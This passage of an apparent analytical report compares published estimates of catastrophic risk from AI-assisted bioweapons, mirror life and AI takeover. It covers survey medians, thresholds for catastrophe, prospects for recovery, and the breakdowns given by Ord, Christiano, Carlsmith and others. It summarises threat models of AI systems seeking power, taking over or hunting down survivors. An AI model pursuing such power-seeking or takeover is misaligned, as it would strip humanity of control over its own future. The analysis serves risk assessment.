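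| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% | The same | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | People cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 | 0.3% | It matches top virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | The same | 0.3% | It enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | People cause an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% | It raises novices' success in the laboratory fivefold | 0.7% |

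The safeguards in the fourth row are protections against tricking AI models into giving dangerous answers, a ban on openly releasing the most capable models, and a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and the customers who place them. The experts thought these would remove most of the added risk. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would only about double the risk of an outbreak, which suggests they expect other obstacles to stop many attackers. Multiplying an estimate of risk by the improvement in a laboratory trial would therefore overstate the added risk.

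These medians are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti wrote the GovAI report and also contributed to the trial and the first survey, and his reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates. Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' first survey also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. The survey's definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, so not all of the 0.3% is risk from misuse.

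### The case for doubt

Some critics think that even the lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk are too high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers who expect engineered pathogens to cause an existential catastrophe have offered too little evidence for their estimates. He is right that a frightening scenario doesn't establish a probability, and that averaging experts' guesses doesn't turn them into measurements.

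The historical record gives sceptics some support, because no terrorist has ever deliberately caused an epidemic. If the risk had been 10% a year, there would have been only about a 4% chance of getting through the past 30 years without one. But that chance would have been 74% at a risk of 1% a year, and 97% at 0.1%. The record is therefore good evidence against very high estimates, but it gives almost no help in choosing between the ones in the table. It also comes almost entirely from a time before attackers could ask a capable AI for help.

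Amodei complains that sceptics keep changing their objection. In 2023 they said AI offered nothing people couldn't find on Google. When models began to provide more than that, they said AI still couldn't help anyone through the whole process. The complaint is a little unfair, because the second objection held up reasonably well in the 2025 trial. Still, an objection based on what a particular model can't do applies only while that model is among the best.

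A more durable objection concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from instructions. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so it would be unwise to rely on people's inexperience for security. The trial supports both sides to some extent. More than nine in ten novices failed, even in a fully equipped laboratory. But five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks with no human teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only trained specialists can do such work. A barrier that stops 93% of people is valuable against a handful of attackers but much less reassuring against thousands.

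The sceptics' case is stronger for catastrophe than for attacks in general. Every annual estimate in the table uses a threshold of 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, far below a global catastrophe. In Righetti's model, an epidemic that takes off kills 2.5 million people on average. He also notes that forecasters, and biosecurity experts in particular, think a human-caused epidemic is much less likely to kill over 100 million people than the history of natural pandemics would imply. But his model leaves out states and well-funded groups, which might produce something deadlier.

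The annual risk of destruction is therefore lower than the 1% annual risk of an epidemic. If one such epidemic in 100 killed a large share of humanity (another invented figure), the annual risk of a global catastrophe from this source would be 1 in 10,000. The risk of an existential catastrophe would be lower still, by an amount that depends on how likely the survivors were to recover.

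## Judging whether the damage is permanent

A would-be ruler aims for permanence, and after a coup can use obedient AI to keep things as they are. After a plague that leaves nobody in charge, the survivors may be few, ill and hungry, but no one is trying to stop them from rebuilding, so the damage is permanent only if it lasts without anyone maintaining it.

A plague could kill most people, and the survivors' descendants could still have a flourishing civilisation a few centuries later. But commonly used thresholds mostly don't measure whether anyone would survive or recover.

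### Where sources draw the line

The lowest thresholds are in law. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of their most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

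An attack like Aum Shinrikyo's would probably cross California's threshold today if an AI model had given the attackers expert help, but it wouldn't come close to any of the other thresholds discussed here. Fifty casualties is a sensible place for a law to start, since a law that applied only after 100 million deaths would be useless. But a company reporting on catastrophic risk under SB 53 may be describing an event that civilisation would easily survive.

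Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or cause comparable harm. That death toll is two million times California's figure, but about 1.2% of the people now alive. Their list of catastrophic risks includes world domination by whoever controls advanced AI, and a series of disruptions that ends in irrecoverable collapse. Those two outcomes would be permanent, but humanity might recover from an event that killed 100 million people.

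In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about two levels of harm. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant the population fell below 5,000. A forecast of extinction could therefore be correct while several thousand people were still alive.

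Christiano has published estimates of the chance that "most humans die". When a reader asked what he meant by "most", he said more than half.

| Source | Threshold | Would 1 billion deaths in two years meet it? | Would the death of 99.99% of humanity meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Yes, if an AI model contributed in one of the listed ways | Yes, on the same condition |
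| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 100 million deaths, or comparable harm | Yes | Yes |
| The tournament, for catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | Yes | Yes, if it happened within five years |
| Bostrom, for devastation | 15% of humanity dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade | Only if output fell far enough | Yes |
| Christiano | More than half of humanity dead | No | Yes |
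| The tournament, for extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | No |

A billion people is about 12% of the world's 8.2 billion, so a pandemic that killed a billion would be a catastrophe by some of these definitions and not by others. If those deaths were spread evenly over eight years, only about 7.6% of humanity would die in any five-year period, and the pandemic would no longer count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition.

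The philosopher Toby Ord includes permanence in his definition of an existential catastrophe, which is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Hadshar notes that this is strictly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction. Ord's definition also covers a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

### Why some people would probably survive

Forecasters in the tournament argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. They were discussing AI that kills people in pursuit of its own goals, but the argument applies at least as well to a small cult. The cult may want everyone dead, but it could not reach every island and mountain valley.

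In May 2025, a researcher who led a RAND study wrote in Scientific American that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To bring the population below 5,000, a disease would have to leave at most about one survivor per 1.6 million people. If a few thousand people are enough for recovery, some outcomes that the tournament counts as extinction might not be permanent.

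People also differ in their response to infection, and some may carry rare genetic resistance. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of Europe's population. The plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, may have killed more than a tenth of everyone alive. Neither ended civilisation, even though nobody at the time knew what caused the disease or had an effective treatment.

People can survive an epidemic without being resistant, because it can die out before it reaches everyone. The simplest textbook model assumes that everyone mixes at random and nobody reacts to the danger. In that model, a disease that passes from each early patient to three others infects about 94% of the population. The other 6%, nearly 500 million people worldwide, never catch it.

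Real people would react to an outbreak by avoiding one another. In the same model, if they cut their contacts by more than two-thirds, each patient would infect fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak would shrink. The deadlier the disease, the harder people would presumably try to avoid contact. This would protect them much less if they learned of the outbreak late or had to keep meeting to get food.

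David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, doubts that biological misuse is an existential risk in the near term. He argues that engineering a pathogen is much harder than people assume. Few groups have the sophistication to use near-human AI for it, and AI tools that helped them would also speed up many defences. He finds it very implausible that anyone would create something ten times worse than natural diseases.

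Manheim's argument is more reassuring about extinction than about a global catastrophe. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed more than 50 million people, close to 3% of the world's population. A disease five times worse would kill about 14% today, more than enough to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Manheim doesn't call the risk low, and he limits his claim to the near term because he thinks a malign actor with far more powerful AI might have many ways to take over.

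### How a disaster could still be final

The RAND team judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone and AI could help them reach the whole world quickly. The main obstacle it identified was that communities would inevitably isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so extinction would also require finding and killing the people in those communities.

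Repeated attacks would also leave fewer survivors than a single one. If each attack killed 94% of the people still alive, the second would leave about 29 million and the third fewer than 2 million. These figures are too low, because many people would have survived the earlier attacks by being remote, cautious or resistant, and a later attack would probably kill a smaller share of them.

Someone also has to carry out the later attacks. A cult whose members die in the first plague can't hunt down the survivors. RAND's scenario avoids this problem by having an AI do the killing. Human attackers might avoid it by ordering AI agents to continue after their deaths. This would be somewhat like lasting rule, since a system would still be working to stop humanity from recovering. But the system would need electricity, spare parts and machines that could act in the physical world, and a plague would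 kill most of the people who supply them. This scenario therefore requires much more capable AI than one in which a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic.

The damage could be permanent even if humanity survived. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that engineered pandemics could kill more than half of the world's population, and that they might cause extinction or enough damage that civilisation never recovers. This second outcome could happen even if the disease didn't reach every community, but something would have to keep the survivors' descendants poor and few in number permanently.

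How the survivors are distributed matters a great deal. Eight hundred thousand people in one fertile region could keep farms, schools and workshops going. The same number in 8,000 groups of 100 could lose one group after another to bad harvests, disease or fighting, and few groups would include anyone who knew how to make steel or antibiotics. Survivors who spend all their time getting food may not be able to teach their children skills they no longer use. A drought or war that a populous world could survive might also wipe them out.

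There are still good reasons to expect recovery. A plague leaves buildings, libraries, metals and domesticated crops intact, none of which the first farmers inherited. Survivors would know that electricity and vaccines are possible, even if they had forgotten the details. But earlier generations have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might be slower than the first. A recovery that took 2,000 years would be terrible for everyone who lived through it, but it wouldn't permanently destroy humanity's potential.

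Nobody has watched a global industrial civilisation collapse, so any estimate of recovery relies on analogy. The analogies support a fairly high chance of recovery if millions of people survive in places where they can farm and trade. The case for recovery is much weaker if only a few thousand scattered people survive, or if whatever killed everyone else is still present.

### Mirror life

The most serious argument that a biological disaster might be permanent concerns mirror organisms, which nobody has made. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" nucleotides. A mirror organism would reverse both, as a left glove reverses a right one. Evolution can't make this change in small steps, but scientists might one day build such an organism in a laboratory.

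In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called on scientists not to create mirror bacteria. According to a J. Craig Venter Institute release, *Researchers call global discussion about possible risks mirror bacteria*, the paper's 38 authors worked in nine countries and published a 300-page technical report alongside it. Some had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. Most were sceptical at first that such bacteria could pose major risks, but changed their minds as they studied the question.

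Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could therefore escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They might also escape many of the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

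This would undermine several reasons for expecting survivors. An ordinary epidemic fades when it runs out of people to infect, but a bacterium that lived in the environment and infected many species could expose people again and again. A remote community could keep out travellers more easily than wildlife, and quarantine would do little to protect its crops. Human genetic variation might also help less if the bacterium avoided defences that nearly everyone relies on.

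Medicine might protect some people from mirror bacteria without ending the threat. Adamala and colleagues considered countermeasures including mirror antibiotics and resistant crops, and judged them very unlikely to stop or reverse the spread. Nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems, where the bacteria would also be evolving. They thought even a mirror bacterium that infected fewer species could do "unprecedented and irreversible harm".

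The warning is much less definite than a prediction of human extinction, and a forecaster who cites it as evidence for that outcome is adding an inference. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and give no probability that a mirror bacterium would behave this way. There is no mirror organism to test, so they rely partly on experiments with mirror proteins, which resist the processing that normally helps to trigger an immune response. They also note that mirror bacteria could be worse than ordinary ones at obtaining some nutrients, which might limit where they could live. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, quote the technical report as warning that mirror organisms could fatally infect humans, but the extinctions it mentions are of "vulnerable plant and animal species".

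Adamala and colleagues thought that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. AI that speeds up biological research might shorten that time, but a lone attacker with a chatbot is still very unlikely to create mirror life. A more plausible creator is a well-funded laboratory, perhaps one with peaceful aims, whose work somebody else could later misuse. Adamala and colleagues expect that others could remove built-in safeguards fairly easily once the organism existed, so they want nobody to make even a supposedly harmless version and want funders to refuse to support attempts.

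Mirror life should therefore be estimated separately from more ordinary pandemics. The chance that someone causes a large outbreak with an engineered virus may be considerable, but the chance that it does permanent damage looks small. With mirror bacteria, a large outbreak may be unlikely but have a considerable chance of doing permanent damage. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, sets out to assess both the likelihood of each risk and the robustness of the evidence for it. The evidence on mirror life is serious enough to justify not building it, but far too thin to support a precise probability.

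### From "most humans die" to extinction

Published estimates often leave out the step from mass death to permanent loss. Christiano estimated a 9% chance that most humans would die for reasons other than AI takeover, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He then added the same 9% to his total for humanity irreversibly ruining its future, calling it "additional extinction probability". When a reader questioned this, he said he was "being imprecise" and had implicitly assumed the two probabilities were very similar. He thought the assumption was roughly true but wasn't sure exactly what his view was.

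Christiano was more candid about this assumption than most forecasters, and he had already warned readers that his numbers were rough guesses. But it affects the part of his estimate that would include misuse for destruction. A war that killed 60% of humanity would leave more than 3 billion people, and he gave no argument that they would die out or fail to rebuild.

A commenter replying to Christiano's estimates took nearly the opposite view, that the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover and some other failures, which have "no outer feedback loop keeping things on the rails". Survivors of a plague are free to try to repair the damage, but people under a ruler they can't remove may have no power to do so, even if they have just as much reason.

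The commenter also thought that derailing the world would take active effort. That is less comforting in the case of misuse, because a doomsday cult would be making that effort. The commenter also thought misuse had a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because AI would be so good at making weapons. Still, for the damage to be permanent, the effort would have to continue or the damage would have to be complete the first time.

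The missing step is easy to write down. Let C be the probability of an event that kills more than half of humanity, e the chance that such an event kills everyone, and r the chance that any survivors never recover. The probability of an existential catastrophe from such events is then

C × [e + (1 − e) × r].

Suppose three forecasters all put C, the probability of the disaster, at 2%. The first sets e at 5% and r at 10%, which gives a result of 0.29%. The second sets both e and r at 1% and gets about 0.04%. The third treats "most humans die" as equivalent to extinction and gets the full 2%, about fifty times the second forecaster's result.

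The tournament gives some idea of how forecasters judge a similar step, from catastrophe to extinction. For engineered pathogens, the median superforecaster's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was about 80 times that of extinction, while for AI it was only about six times, possibly because an AI could keep pursuing survivors after a pathogen had stopped spreading. But *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biorisk experts' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Neither group had a past human extinction to learn from, so a forecaster who uses either number should also find out what that group assumed about remote communities, repeated attacks and recovery.

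## Finding destruction in the estimates of individual authors

A well-known researcher's view of AI risk is usually reported as one or two probabilities. Readers have to check the question the researcher was answering to learn whether those probabilities include misuse for destruction.

### Pandemics listed apart from AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 6 and broke that down by hazard. He gave unaligned AI the highest estimate, 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He gave another 1 in 30 to unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 to a group of "other" dangers that includes dystopias.

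Quoting the 1 in 10 as Ord's estimate of AI risk may therefore leave out pandemics that people cause with AI's help. Four years after giving that estimate, Ord discussed such pandemics in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, but in the part on pandemics, before he turned to AI. He said that very few people want to use catastrophic bioweapons, but that language models were increasing the number who could, and so the chance that one of them would want to. He saw this as speeding up an existing trend, in which new biological techniques soon become available to people with less skill and simpler laboratories.

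The 1 in 30 covers engineered pandemics whether or not AI played any part, so it is not an estimate of AI misuse either. One of Ord's main worries was that well-meaning scientists would make a pathogen more dangerous and then let it escape. If half of these catastrophes needed AI's help (an invented share), misuse for destruction would account for about 1.7% over the century, and none of it would appear in his figure for AI.

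"Unaligned AI" may include some misuse. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that the book never defines the term exactly. Ord mostly describes an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions builders who want to win wars or maximise profits, and "the risks arising from deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems". The 1 in 10 might include those risks, or Ord might have thought them negligible or not estimated them. A dictatorship that relies on obedient AI could belong to the 1 in 10, to the 1 in 50 for "other" dangers, or to neither, whereas an engineered plague has an obvious place in his list.

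Ord warned that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls that margin surprisingly precise for this subject. Even within it, the risk from engineered pandemics could be as high as 1 in 10 and the risk from unaligned AI as low as 1 in 30, which would reverse their order.

In the 2024 talk, Ord thought none of his numbers had changed much, partly because he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten. He called the news on pandemics mixed. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, and he was excited about cleaner indoor air and sequencing methods that can detect an unknown pathogen. His figures are now best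 read as history, because he made the original estimate before chatbots could give useful help with biology and reaffirmed it more than a year before the 2025 laboratory trial of novices.

Critics have mostly attacked the pandemic figure for being too high. *Exaggerating the risks part 13* argues that Ord doesn't give enough support for it. Another critic of the book argues that a pathogen could cause extinction only if it were biologically possible, someone were able to make it and test it widely without being caught, and public health measures and medicine both failed. This is a good case against a high probability of extinction, but Ord's estimate also covers a collapse from which survivors never recover, and the critic says much less about that.

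### War and terrorism on a line of their own

Paul Christiano published his estimates in 2023 because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he thought that the question had several versions with different answers. Three of his totals overlap:

| Outcome | Total | How he divided it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by systems that those systems build |
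| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% other failures |

By "powerful" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave more destructive war and terrorism as examples of other reasons most humans might die, so misuse for destruction belongs in the 9%. The 15% covers people driving themselves crazy, making unwise commitments or creating a permanent dystopia, so misuse for seizing power presumably belongs there.

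The 9% still covers more than misuse for destruction. It includes deaths that follow directly from building AI and deaths from anything else that goes wrong while technology is changing very fast. Christiano said he wouldn't describe the second kind as "from AI", though he doubted most people would find the distinction comforting. His answer could therefore be 22%, 46% or something in between, depending on how someone phrases the question, and it might or might not include a war fought with new weapons that AI helped to invent.

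He said the numbers were rough, asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said that they changed from day to day. Only the 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his job. He wouldn't recommend deferring to that estimate, and "definitely" not to the others.

A commenter replied with rival estimates, including a 10% chance that misuse would be "existentially bad". The commenter saw no particularly strong argument for any one misuse scenario but expected AI to be very good at making weapons.

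Misuse adds about 7 percentage points to the commenter's 31% estimate of doom, not the full 10. The commenter set aside 33% for outcomes that fit none of the categories, and 10% of the remaining 67% is 6.7%. That leaves 60.3%. The commenter thought there was a 40% chance that AI would become able to take over the world before anybody solved alignment, and 40% of 60.3% is 24.1%. The commenter didn't show this working, but it reproduces the published figures of 24% for takeover and 31% for doom.

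Most of those points seem to represent destruction. The commenter thought many people would live reasonably well after about half of all takeovers, and put the chance of everyone dying at 15% to 20%. Half of the takeover figure plus all of the misuse figure comes to about 19%. The estimates fit together only if nearly all the misuse the commenter had in mind would kill everyone, although the commenter never says so.

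In reply, Christiano called the world reasonably robust against extinction, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier estimate of a 9% chance of extinction for reasons other than takeover. He may have put little weight on the 9% figure.

Christiano has since become much more worried about takeover. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that AI may soon automate AI research and set off a very rapid acceleration, with a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also put it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

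A larger estimate from the same month covers more than takeover. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, quotes Christiano as saying there is a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that, within a year, misalignment will stop people from going about life normally. That includes people who are dead or enslaved, but also those who suffer collateral damage.

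None of these newer figures replaces the 9%, because all of them concern AI that acts against people's wishes. The old 9% and the new 10% shouldn't be added together, because the first covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives and the second covers a single calendar year. Faster progress might also have raised or lowered his estimate of the risk from war and terrorism.

### A report about power-seeking only

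Some estimates leave out destruction by design. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, builds an argument from six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
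4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so Carlsmith's estimate is the probability that all six are true. He put it at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in a May 2022 note.

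An AI system that helps a cult start a plague could satisfy the first two premises, but it would not satisfy the fourth, because it does what its users ask and doesn't seek power for itself. The plague could kill everyone by 2070 without making Carlsmith's conclusion true. The same goes for a dictator whose AI obeys every order.

Carlsmith calls his subject "a very specific type of worry" and says that AI might lead to existential catastrophe in other ways, so it is misleading to quote his 10% as the risk from AI in general. Because he defines his subject so clearly, a forecaster can add an estimate of misuse to his figure with little danger of counting anything twice. Adding one to Ord's 1 in 10 is more likely to count something twice, since nobody can be sure what that figure already includes.

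### Bioweapons in a mixed category

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, describes a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humans, given how hard companies are currently working on safety. He would put the chance at 50% if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage.

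If those first AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander estimates a further 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential. He says the AIs might be partly misaligned or serve a regime with abhorrent values. Something might also go wrong on the way to superintelligence, such as nuclear war or a bioweapon that kills everyone.

The 30% applies only to the remaining 80%, so this second group accounts for 24% and the total is 44%. None of these estimates has a fixed date. Alexander's median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, and he thinks there is an even chance that the point of no return will follow within ten years.

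Alexander doesn't divide the 24%, so misuse for destruction could be almost any part of it. Bioweapons would account for 2.4% if they made up a tenth of the group and 12% if they made up half. His reasons suggest that he would give them a small share. He expects companies to train their closed models heavily against helping with such weapons. He also expects that, unless open models become too expensive to produce first, governments will ban them after the first "warning shot", an AI-related disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as 11 September or the start of COVID-19 did.

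The first half of this is plausible for models that people can use only through a company, but Axios notes that companies in China and the United States are building powerful models, some of which anyone can download for free. The second half is less certain, because Alexander himself gives only a 50% chance of any warning shot before the point of no return. The first major disaster might also be the plague itself.

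Alexander is also relaxed about seizures of power. He thinks a corporate coup would need too many conspirators, and that most successful dictators would have no reason to be brutal once AI had made everyone rich and their own position secure. His 24% therefore includes dictatorships only when the ruler has abhorrent values. Someone who agreed with him about how often coups succeed, but counted any permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, would give a higher estimate.

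### An even split between control and everything else

An entry in a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy tried to separate loss of control from other disasters and to show the working. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, by 2070. It then puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 11.7%, almost evenly divided:

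| Cause | Existential | Recoverable | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Other AGI-related catastrophes | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Both causes together | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

The 26% came from Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts. In May 2023 its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. They also gave a 46% chance that, if a global catastrophe happened, an AI failure would be the cause. Multiplying the two gives about 17%. The essay divided this by 65%, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get the risk if AGI arrives by then.

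The essay then sorted these catastrophes with a tree of scenarios. Its branches depend on how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. Each branch ends with a judgment of how likely loss of control is and how likely the world is to recover. By this estimate, loss of control accounts for 35% of the catastrophes and everything else for 65%.

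The even split therefore depends on how often civilisation recovers. Other catastrophes are nearly twice as common as loss of control in this model, but only about 36% of them are permanent, compared with about 63% for loss of control. The essay puts the chance of permanence at 20% or more for every group of scenarios in which people keep control, on the grounds that engineered pandemics and nuclear wars would be so devastating. It argues that losing 95% of the population could be enough for civilisation to collapse, because survivors would have no fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery. If only 5% of the other catastrophes were permanent, their contribution would fall from 6.0% to about 0.8%, and loss of control would again make up most of the total.

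The essay cites similar estimates as some reassurance about its total, but they support it less than they appear to. It gets 12% from Metaculus by multiplying the 17% by a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. The essay's own 11.7% assumes AGI by 2070, and with the same assumption the Metaculus figure would rise to about 18%. The essay also cites Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10%, which covers only power-seeking AI. It acknowledges that its own figure for that danger is below 5%, which is less than half of Carlsmith's.

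Of all these estimates, the 6.0% comes closest to a separate figure for misuse, but it covers every AGI-related catastrophe except loss of control, including human seizures of power and wars that AI makes worse. It also assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. The essay gives that a 65% chance, which makes the unconditional figure about 3.9%.

In the comments, a reader doubted that a pandemic made with AI would differ much from those people already prepare for, and so thought ordinary biosecurity should work if humans kept control of the AI. The reply was that AI might produce highly novel strains, but also that the essay would have been better if its writers had talked to a few researchers.

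### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most of the figures that reached the public in 2025 and 2026 are totals with no breakdown. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) collects several. Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. In 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

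Amodei has written carefully on the subject, but his total reveals little about how likely he thinks each kind of misuse is. His January 2026 essay distinguishes misuse for destruction from misuse for control, but it doesn't divide the 25%. His phrase could also cover outcomes that are terrible but not existential, so it would be wrong to treat the 25% as a probability of extinction and then divide it between the two kinds of misuse.

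Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all that runs from bad actors with AI weapons to systems that escape control, but not every estimate covers the whole range. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news report, he considers the risk from current models low and worries instead about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. If a cult used an ordinary chatbot to make a plague that killed everyone, that would count as extinction, but he doesn't seem to have had that kind of misuse in mind.

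Itemised estimates should be more helpful because they show which scenarios a person considered. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (2026) goes through 11 claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as that AI won't try to conquer the universe. Nearly all concern misaligned AI. Misuse could fit under only one, the claim that people will enjoy peace once they have aligned superintelligence. Someone who doubts that claim might be thinking of terrorists, dictators or a war between states.

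Even with a probability for that one claim, readers could not tell how much of the final total comes from misuse. In an earlier version, the same author calculated 37.5% from the 11 claims, thought it far too high, and reduced it to 3.38% to allow for biases and for considerations outside the model. This adjustment applies to the total, so readers can't tell from the final number whether it should have been stronger for rogue AI than for bioweapons, or the other way round.

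The most flexible recent attempt is an online tool that lets users enter their own probabilities into a branching diagram. Herrington presents it in *We made a map of the doom debate* on behalf of a team from AI Safety Camp 2026, a research programme. The diagram first separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from those in which it doesn't. It then divides the first group by whether most of the danger comes from one system or several, whether a single dangerous system has an internal model of the danger, and whether that system expects the danger to occur.

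None of these branches depends on whether the AI is obeying anybody. Suppose a capable system helps a cult design a plague and understands what will happen. If most of the danger comes from that one system, the scenario falls into the same final category as a rogue superintelligence that plans to kill everyone. A user can get a separate estimate for the release of a bioweapon by putting that event at the top of the diagram in place of an existential catastrophe, but then has to work out how many such releases would cause a permanent catastrophe. The tool also offers ready-made worldviews of prominent people, but AI generated these from public statements and the people haven't endorsed them, so they are no substitute for estimates those people have given themselves.

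### Reasons and the defender argument

Few of these authors give much reason for their misuse number. Christiano gives none for his 9%, and the commenter who replied to him gives one clause about weapons. Ord supports his worry about engineered pandemics with evidence on laboratory escapes and how quickly techniques spread, but this evidence doesn't show why the risk should be 1 in 30 rather than, say, 1 in 300. Alexander gives specific reasons for hope about bioweapons but none for the number he gives the category that includes them. The 2023 essay explains its estimate most explicitly, but its most important inputs are a website's forecasts and its writers' own judgments about recovery.

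None of them uses the defender argument to reach a low estimate for misuse. Alexander's hope about bioweapons depends on attackers not getting useful help from AI, whereas in the defender argument, attackers get that help and lose anyway. Ord welcomes technologies that help defence more than offence, such as those for cleaner air, but he doesn't claim that the defenders' greater resources will determine the outcome.

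Asked what would happen if some AI developers were careless and governments passed no new AI laws, Christiano said it was unclear that this would lead to a takeover. He assumed that police forces and armies would buy AI systems and use them to enforce the law and defeat competitors who also had AI. He did not extend this reasoning to war or terrorism.

The 2023 essay considers in an appendix whether people could use AGI that they control to defend against an engineered plague, and rejects the idea. It agrees that this would reduce the chance of permanent damage, but says that the attacker has a much bigger advantage, without offering evidence for the size of that advantage. A critic of Ord's book argues the opposite with slightly more support. The critic says that as a technique spreads, more people can use it to cure diseases as well as to cause them, and that far more research goes into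 preventing disease than causing it.

A low misuse estimate from any of these authors is therefore not evidence that the author trusts well-equipped defenders. A forecaster who does trust them also can't assume that these authors have already lowered their estimates for that reason.

| Author and year | Question and time span | Where destruction is | Separate figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020, little changed in 2024 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Under engineered pandemics, apart from unaligned AI (1 in 10) | None for AI misuse; 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with or without AI |
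| Carlsmith, 2021, raised in 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Excluded | None; the total is about 5%, later over 10% |
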